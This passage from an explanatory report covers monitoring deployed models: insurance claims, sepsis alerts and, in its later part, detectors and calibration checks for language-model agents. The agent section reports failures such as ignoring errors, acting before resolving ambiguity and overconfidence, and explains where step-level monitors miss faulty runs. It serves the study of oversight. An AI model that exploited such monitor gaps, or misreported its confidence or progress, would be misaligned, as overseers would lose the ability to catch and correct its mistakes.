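The insurer may also replace the claims system. If the monitor uses the system's outputs or uncertainty, scores from the old version are not comparable with those from the new one. The insurer then has to run the reference claims through the new version and recalculate their scores.

The insurer can keep its labels if they record the right decision and not just whether the old system was wrong. If the new version pays a claim that the old one wrongly refused, the insurer can mark the new decision as correct without another review. A label that records only "wrong amount" is of little use once the new version proposes a different amount.

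Developers will also want to train the new version on these labelled claims, since they are the best data the insurer has. The system would then probably make fewer mistakes on the reference claims than on new ones, so the two sets would no longer be exchangeable. Feng and colleagues therefore require separate data for updating a model and for monitoring it.

The simulations tested how retraining affects alarms by making a model's predictors suddenly less informative and comparing a fixed model with one that kept learning. After a large change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 cases. After a smaller change, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, often because the model had recovered before the monitor had enough evidence. A missing alarm in such a case can be good news, but the mistakes made before the recovery still affect patients or customers.

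Feng and colleagues also tested a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using records from a San Francisco hospital. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020 when the model was fixed, and its chart suggested the change had begun in May. It found no change when the model was retrained every ten patients. However, the retrained model's monitor collected its baseline from July 2019 to October 2020, which included months of pandemic patients. The test therefore can't show that retraining prevented the decline.

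### Labels that exist only for reviewed cases

Retraining can make a monitor worse if its labels come only from the claims it flags. In the earlier calibration table, 503 claims scored 0.6 or higher and contained 24 of the day's 50 mistakes. If an insurer reviewed only those claims and recorded all the others as correct, its data would show no mistakes among claims that scored 0.5 or lower. A monitor retrained on that data would give such claims a zero probability of being mistaken.

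A later change could then go unnoticed. If a fault tripled the mistakes among low-scoring claims from 26 to 78 a day, reviewers would still find 24 mistakes in 503 files.

Reviewing a random 5% of the unflagged claims, about 475 files a day, would break this cycle. Each mistake found in this sample represents 20, so an average of 1.3 a day indicates 26 among all unflagged claims. After the fault, the average would rise to 3.9. When the insurer retrains the monitor, it should give these mistakes 20 times the weight of those from flagged claims. Otherwise, the data would still understate the risk at low scores.

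### Interventions that prevent the predicted outcome

In medicine, acting on a prediction can change the outcome needed to check it. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a group of patients has a 40% risk of septic shock, and early antibiotics lower that risk to 10%. Only 10% of the group then develop shock, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk fourfold. Retraining it on these records would lower its risk estimates for the patients who most need treatment.

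*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that a hospital has to define in causal terms what it monitors. Here, the hospital needs to know how many patients would have developed shock without the additional treatment, but nobody observes that outcome for patients who received it.

Feng and colleagues examine whether a hospital can monitor its risk predictions using only untreated patients. Overall accuracy among these patients is misleading, because clinicians mostly leave low-risk patients untreated. But comparing predicted and observed risk among untreated patients with the same prediction can work under either of two assumptions.

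- **Treatment depends only on known information.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, those who receive treatment would have fared no differently without it from those who don't. If clinicians also use other recorded information, the comparison has to take that into account.
- **The selection bias stays constant.** Clinicians may treat patients who look sicker than the model suggests, so that untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of only 30%. If this gap of 10 percentage points doesn't change, a rise from 30% to 45% among the untreated still reveals a rise of 15 points among all such patients.

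Their monitor adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. In its simplest form the statistic is

C(t) = max over s ≤ t of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)|, for i from s to t,

where yᵢ is 1 if untreated patient i had the outcome and pᵢ is the predicted risk. Taking the maximum over all starting points s means that the monitor doesn't have to know when a change began. It sets the alarm threshold by simulating outcomes from the unchanged model many times. In tests with a target of 10%, false alarms were too frequent when the initial sample was small but approached the target as it grew.

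When clinicians trust a model too much, its deterioration can take longer to detect. In one simulation, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost nobody below it. When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, detection took much longer because few of them remained untreated. When the change affected low-risk and high-risk patients alike, trust made little difference. Feng and colleagues suggest randomly withholding the model's recommendations from some patients where doing so is ethical.

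The second assumption can also fail because of the change itself. If clinicians notice that the model has become unreliable, they may rely more on their own judgement, which alters the selection bias. In the worst simulated case, where both changes happened at once, the chance of detection fell by 30%.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used model sold by the medical records company Epic Systems, alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020, a period that includes the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. These alerts are decisions of the monitored system, not alarms from a monitor. The table compares the weeks that began 21 days before and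 21 days after the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

The University of Michigan turned off its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many alerts.

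Wong and colleagues attribute the higher share to cancelled elective surgery and sicker remaining patients. Cancellations can't explain the whole increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have had an alert, the other 6,634 would have had 953 alerts, or 14%. The 410 additional alerts must come from sicker patients, the model's response to a new disease, or both. Wong and colleagues can't separate these causes because they didn't measure whether the alerts were correct.

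A monitor without labels could have detected the change earlier. The share of patients with an alert was between 8.5% and 9.6% in each of the eight weeks before the first cases, and it was 10.6% in the week after the week of the first case. Because there were fewer patients, the number of alerts was still normal at 911 a day, so a monitor that tracked only that number would have missed the change. The hospitals could not have determined from either figure whether to turn the alerts off.

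Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The second version's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. At a detection rate of 60%, its precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

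The score needed to reach that detection rate ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's cut-off could therefore get far more alerts than it expected, or miss far more cases. The same could happen to a hospital that kept its old cut-off after an update.

The alerts may also have influenced the labels. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. This would make alerts look more accurate than they are, whereas treatment that prevents the outcome makes them look less accurate. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates were no different from historical ones, which is some evidence against a large effect. But the hospitals had previously used the old version's alerts, which may have influenced the historical rates in the same way.

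Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran the second version on 198,494 visits in 2024 at Mass General Brigham, one of the four health systems in the 2021 study. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition the hospitals had trained it on. At a cut-off that caught 82% of cases, about one alert in nine was correct.

They also scored the same predictions against two other established definitions of sepsis. The share of visits that counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94. If a hospital switched definitions, its patients and scores would stay the same but the right answers would change, as they did for the claims office after the court ruling.

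## Monitoring language-model agents

The claims system described so far makes one decision per claim. An insurer might replace it with a language-model agent, which works through a task in many steps by using tools and reading their output. To settle a claim, the agent might open the file, look up the policy, request a repair estimate, email the customer and issue the payment. SR 26-2 excludes such agents, but their users still have to find the agents' mistakes.

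The monitor now has to judge a whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory or run. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, write it as

T = {I, (r₁, a₁, o₁), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)},

where I is the instruction and each step consists of the agent's reasoning r, its action a and the observation o that comes back.

A step that looks harmless on its own can be part of a faulty run. If an agent issues the same $2,000 payment twice, the second payment is wrong even though the two steps are identical. An agent can also reach a correct result through a faulty process, for example by paying a windscreen claim without opening the policy when the customer happens to be covered.

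Failed runs can contain good steps. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly went to the toilet and searched the shelves, but then invented a nonexistent drawer and failed. Labelling every step of that run as wrong would mislabel the first few.

### False flags add up over a run

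Suppose a monitor checks every step with a false alarm rate of 1%. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a correct run of 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%.

Even if the agent handled all 10,000 of the day's claims correctly, the insurer would get about 5,000 false flags, spread over nearly 4,000 claims.

Steps in the same run are rarely independent, which can raise or lower the share of runs with a false flag, even though the average stays at half a false flag per run. The share can be as low as 1% if the false flags are concentrated in a few runs, and it reaches 50% if no run gets more than one. The 50% case can easily arise, for example when every run contains one payment and payments have the highest anomaly scores of all steps. The most unusual 1% of steps are then all payments, and the monitor flags half of the payments and therefore half of the runs.

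Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.02% per step would keep the chance of a false alarm in a 50-step run at or below 1%, however the steps depend on each other. A simpler solution is to give each run a single score, such as the highest anomaly score of any of its steps, and compare it with the scores of correct past runs. With 999 reference runs, the monitor flags a new run once one of its steps scores above the tenth-highest reference score. It can check this after every step because the highest score so far cannot fall. If the new run is exchangeable with the reference runs, its chance of ever being falsely flagged is at most 1%. However, reviewers have to read 999 complete runs to build the reference set.

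### Why guarantees for single steps do not cover a run

Kaur and colleagues use conformal p-values to label single steps as successful or failing. They estimate how promising a step is by letting the agent continue from that point many times and averaging the final rewards. To get the usual limit on false flags, they assume the steps are independent draws from the same distribution.

An agent's steps aren't exchangeable, because each action depends on all the steps before it. Their order also carries information, since early steps open files and late ones issue payments. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) lists this lack of exchangeability as the limitation of conformal prediction sets for agents. Even if the guarantee held at every step, it would limit false flags only at each step separately, so false flags would still add up over the run.

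The agent's actions also change the data it sees later. If it opens the policy of another customer with the same name at step 3, the remaining 47 steps concern the wrong policy. Each of those steps may look ordinary by itself, in which case a monitor that examines steps one at a time would not detect the mistake. The mistake may instead lead the agent into unfamiliar situations, where one error makes dozens of steps look anomalous. Kaur and colleagues found that their agents could not correct themselves after going wrong and often kept drifting.

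When the insurer updated its old claims system, it could run the reference claims through the new version and recalculate their scores. But a new version of the agent may send a different query at step 3, and the recorded run contains no reply to it. The insurer therefore has to collect and review new runs, preferably in a test environment where payments have no effect. It can still use test martingales to monitor for changes between runs if each finished run contributes one p-value instead of 50.

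### Detectors tested on artificial anomalies

Labeled faulty runs are scarce, so researchers often make their own. Liu and colleagues built the TrajBench dataset from expert runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and simulated household tasks.

1. A validating model removed runs with unsound reasoning, which left 34,436 of 37,625.
2. The researchers altered one step in a run, usually near the middle. They introduced a reasoning or execution error, added a useless loop or detour, or changed the situation so that the agent should have stopped.
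3. A language model wrote the rest of the run so that it followed from the altered step.
4. The altered step served as the label for where the anomaly began.

This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, split about evenly among three types, each paired with its original run. In a sample of 500, human reviewers agreed with 96.2% of the anomaly types and 94.5% of the locations.

TrajAD is a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on this data. Its F1 for detecting anomalous runs was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model before training. Finding the faulty step was much harder. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.8% of cases, while no untrained model exceeded 9.1%. The description matters because models in preliminary tests scored about 71.5% on the step number alone, often without identifying what was wrong.

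When Liu and colleagues left the household tasks out of the training data, F1 on those tasks barely changed, from 83.8% to 83.1%, but localisation fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. An insurer using such a detector on a new kind of task might therefore learn that a run was faulty but often have to read all 50 steps to find the fault.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small network on 5,752 normal runs to match each task with its sequence of steps and to reconstruct that sequence. A poor match suggests that the plan is wrong for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests that the plan is incoherent. The test anomalies were valid runs into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three unsuitable steps, such as searching for new apps while changing a customer's phone contract.

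F1 was 0.88 on one set of these runs and 0.94 on the other. An isolation forest applied to the average of each run's steps scored 0.53, below the 0.63 a monitor would get by flagging everything. Averaging dilutes a single bad step among the good ones.

Four language models acting as judges had F1 scores from 0.81 to 0.95, so the best judge scored slightly higher than Trajectory Guard, which had a combined F1 of 0.92. Trajectory Guard's main advantage is speed. The small network took 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 892 for the judges. Checking a claim after each of 50 steps would add about 1.6 seconds with Trajectory Guard and 28 to 45 seconds with a judge. However, Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with 11 or more, because the network compresses every run into a summary of the same size. Its F1 could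 be lower still for runs of 50 steps.

### Anomalies in real runs

*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with TrajAD, collected 31,264 runs without planted errors. Agents based on six language models used tools to carry out tasks from a public benchmark, and an automatic check decided whether each result was correct. A language model then labelled the process as normal or anomalous. Anomalies included ignoring errors, relying on weak evidence and writing to a file before resolving an ambiguity in the task. For example, an agent that created a file with a marked placeholder before asking the user for the missing information counted as anomalous.

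Of the 31,135 runs that passed the check, 2,904 had an anomalous process. Only 129 runs failed, so the check may have been easy to pass, and some of the anomalous runs might have failed a stricter check.

Liu and colleagues kept the anomaly labels separate from a risk score, which adds points for events such as writing to a file (2.2), an error message (1.6) or writing while uncertain (3.0). An agent whose task is to create many files gets points for each one, even if every file is correct. For the insurer, a run that pays $100,000 is riskier than one that pays $200, but the larger payment doesn't make the run faulty.

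| Risk score | Runs that passed | Anomalous | Share anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,904 | 1,765 | 92.7% |
| Low or medium | 29,231 | 1,139 | 3.9% |

Of the high-risk runs, 139 were labeled normal. Reviewing only high-risk runs would also miss the 39% of labeled anomalies that were outside that group.

The link between risk and anomalies is probably weaker than the table suggests, because the labelling model was given each run's risk group. A later round of labelling used a single self-contained prompt, and the risk score's AUROC against those labels was 0.756 on a pool with equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-risk runs. The shares in the table would have given an AUROC above 0.9. The comparison is rough because 67 of the 300 runs in the pool had no later label.

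#### Checking the labels against people

Two of the researchers also labelled 300 runs without seeing the model's labels. They agreed on whether a run was anomalous in 278 cases, and settled on 25 anomalous runs. The model's later labels matched the final human labels in 280 cases (93.3%), only five more than if it had labelled every run normal. The model found all 25 anomalies but also flagged 20 normal runs, so only 56% of its anomaly labels were correct. If the original labels contained the same proportion of false alarms, the share of passing runs with an anomalous process would be about 5% instead of 9.3%.

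These labels also affect the detector results. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on the later labels reached an F1 of 0.729 against labels of the same kind, while GPT-5.4, which was not trained on them, reached 0.426. Against the human labels, the trained model's F1 was 0.583. GPT-5.4's F1 on those labels rose from 0.286 to 0.557 when its prompt included the full definitions of the anomalies, so much of its disadvantage came from lacking those definitions. The human labels include only 25 anomalies, and the 95% interval for the trained model's F1 runs from 0.44 to 0.71, which is too wide to rank the two models.

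The next table applies the detectors' error rates to the insurer's 10,000 daily claims, assuming 50 runs are faulty. The false alarm rates are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajAD | 82% | 17% | 1,730 | 2% |
| Trajectory Guard, artificial anomalies | 91% | 5% | 540 | 8% |
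| OpenClawBench detector, human labels | 84% | 9% | 980 | 4% |

The rows show how much high F1 scores depend on tests with many anomalies. About half the runs in the first two tests were anomalous, compared with one in 12 in the third. Because each row comes from different test data, the rows don't show which detector is best.

### How well artificial anomalies represent real ones

Artificial anomalies can differ from normal runs in ways unrelated to the error. In TrajBench, a language model wrote the end of every anomalous run but not of the normal ones, so TrajAD could have learned to recognise that model's style. This might help explain why detection worked so much better than localisation on unfamiliar tasks, since the style would be the same across tasks. A useful control would be to have the same model finish some runs without an altered step and check whether TrajAD flags them.

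Advani acknowledges that using anomalies written by GPT-5 risks making the evaluation circular, and also tested Trajectory Guard on outside data. Trajectory Guard flagged 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, encouragingly close to the 91% for artificial anomalies. But the outside data contained no normal runs, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Trajectory Guard may also have flagged some runs because they came from an unfamiliar source.

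Useless loops and detours make up a third of TrajBench's anomalies but have no category of their own in OpenClawBench. Two kinds account for 86% of the anomalies in OpenClawBench's test data: going ahead despite signs that the agent couldn't do the task, and writing before resolving an ambiguity. The trained detector found 89% of the first kind and 63% of the second. It correctly identified only five of the 55 anomalies of the three rarer kinds, although it flagged some of the rest under the wrong category.

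Artificial anomalies are still the better test of whether a monitor can locate a faulty step, because the researchers know exactly which step they changed. The human-labelled runs are stronger evidence of how many real faults a monitor will catch, even though they are few and come from controlled benchmark tasks.

### How well an agent's confidence predicts failure

A monitor could instead prompt the agent to estimate its chance of success. Lin and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty that this estimate would have to cover. Two are familiar: aleatoric uncertainty, for example from an ambiguous instruction, and epistemic uncertainty, for example from missing knowledge. The other three are specific to agents: tools may return wrong or outdated information, early errors carry over into later steps, and agents that exchange messages can adopt each other's mistakes. Agreement between agents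 may then be weak evidence that they are right, just as five networks could all miss the same bleed.

Calibrated confidence at each step is not enough to predict the result. Suppose a run has two steps and fails if either goes wrong. Each step succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly gives each a probability of 50%. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance of success. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if one step needs heads and the other tails, it never does. In general,

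P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For 50 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, multiplication gives 60.5%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 50% to 99%. In a simulated household with up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that errors tended to occur together, so multiplying the steps' average success rates made the agent look less reliable than it was.

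Counting a step as successful only if the run can still succeed afterwards would solve the problem, but nobody can observe whether it can while the agent is working, and estimating this is as hard as predicting the final result.

#### The evaluation protocol

Lin and colleagues propose asking for the probability of final success at several checkpoints during each run and comparing the answers with what happened. They sort the answers into groups by stated probability and calculate

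TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |share of successes in group m − average stated probability in group m|,

where nₘ of the n answers are in group m. TC-ECE stands for trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, and zero is best. They recommend reporting it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and with AUROC. The protocol also compares every estimator with one that uses only the number of steps taken so far, since long runs often fail. Margins of error come from resampling whole runs, because all checkpoints in a run share one outcome.

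In one experiment, an agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, answered 300 questions that required searching for documents. It could take at most six steps per question and got 65.7% of the questions right. The table covers all 954 steps it took.

| Estimator | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated chance of success | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| The same, recalibrated with isotonic regression | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
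| Product of the agent's confidence in each step | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Position in the run and its final length | 0.097 | 0.204 | 0.645 |

None of the estimators predicted failure well. A constant estimate of 65.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.23. The agent's own estimate was worse than that, and the next three were barely better. The last row had the best Brier score and AUROC, but a monitor could not use it during a run because the final length is unknown until the run ends. Runs that finished in three steps succeeded 77% of the time, but only two of the 15 that reached six steps succeeded.

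The averages also don't show that the agent went from underconfident to overconfident during the run. Its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. At the end of the 15 longest runs, it still gave itself about a 45% chance on average. Recalibration reduced the overall error to 0.028, but the error was still 0.26 at the worst step with at least 30 answers. An insurer that checked only the overall figure would overtrust the agent most in the runs that were going badly.

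The experiment used short runs and an old model, so its numbers don't describe current agents. Lin and colleagues also tested other models, including a frontier model, and across the whole study the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat the step count. They did not test methods trained on whole runs, such as Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which may do better.

#### Which steps to check

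Deciding when to intervene takes more than an accurate probability of failure. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected benefit of intervening now minus that of letting the agent continue. Suppose two runs each have a 20% chance of failure, but one agent is about to open a file and the other is about to send a payment. Only the payment needs a review before the next step, because opening the wrong file is easy to undo.

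Checking only steps that are hard to undo also limits false flags. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, checking all 50 steps in a claim gives a 39.5% chance of at least one false flag. If only two of those steps are hard to undo, checking just those two lowers the chance to 2%. The monitor would miss earlier mistakes when they happen, but it could still catch them before they cost money if it evaluated each payment using the whole run that led to it.
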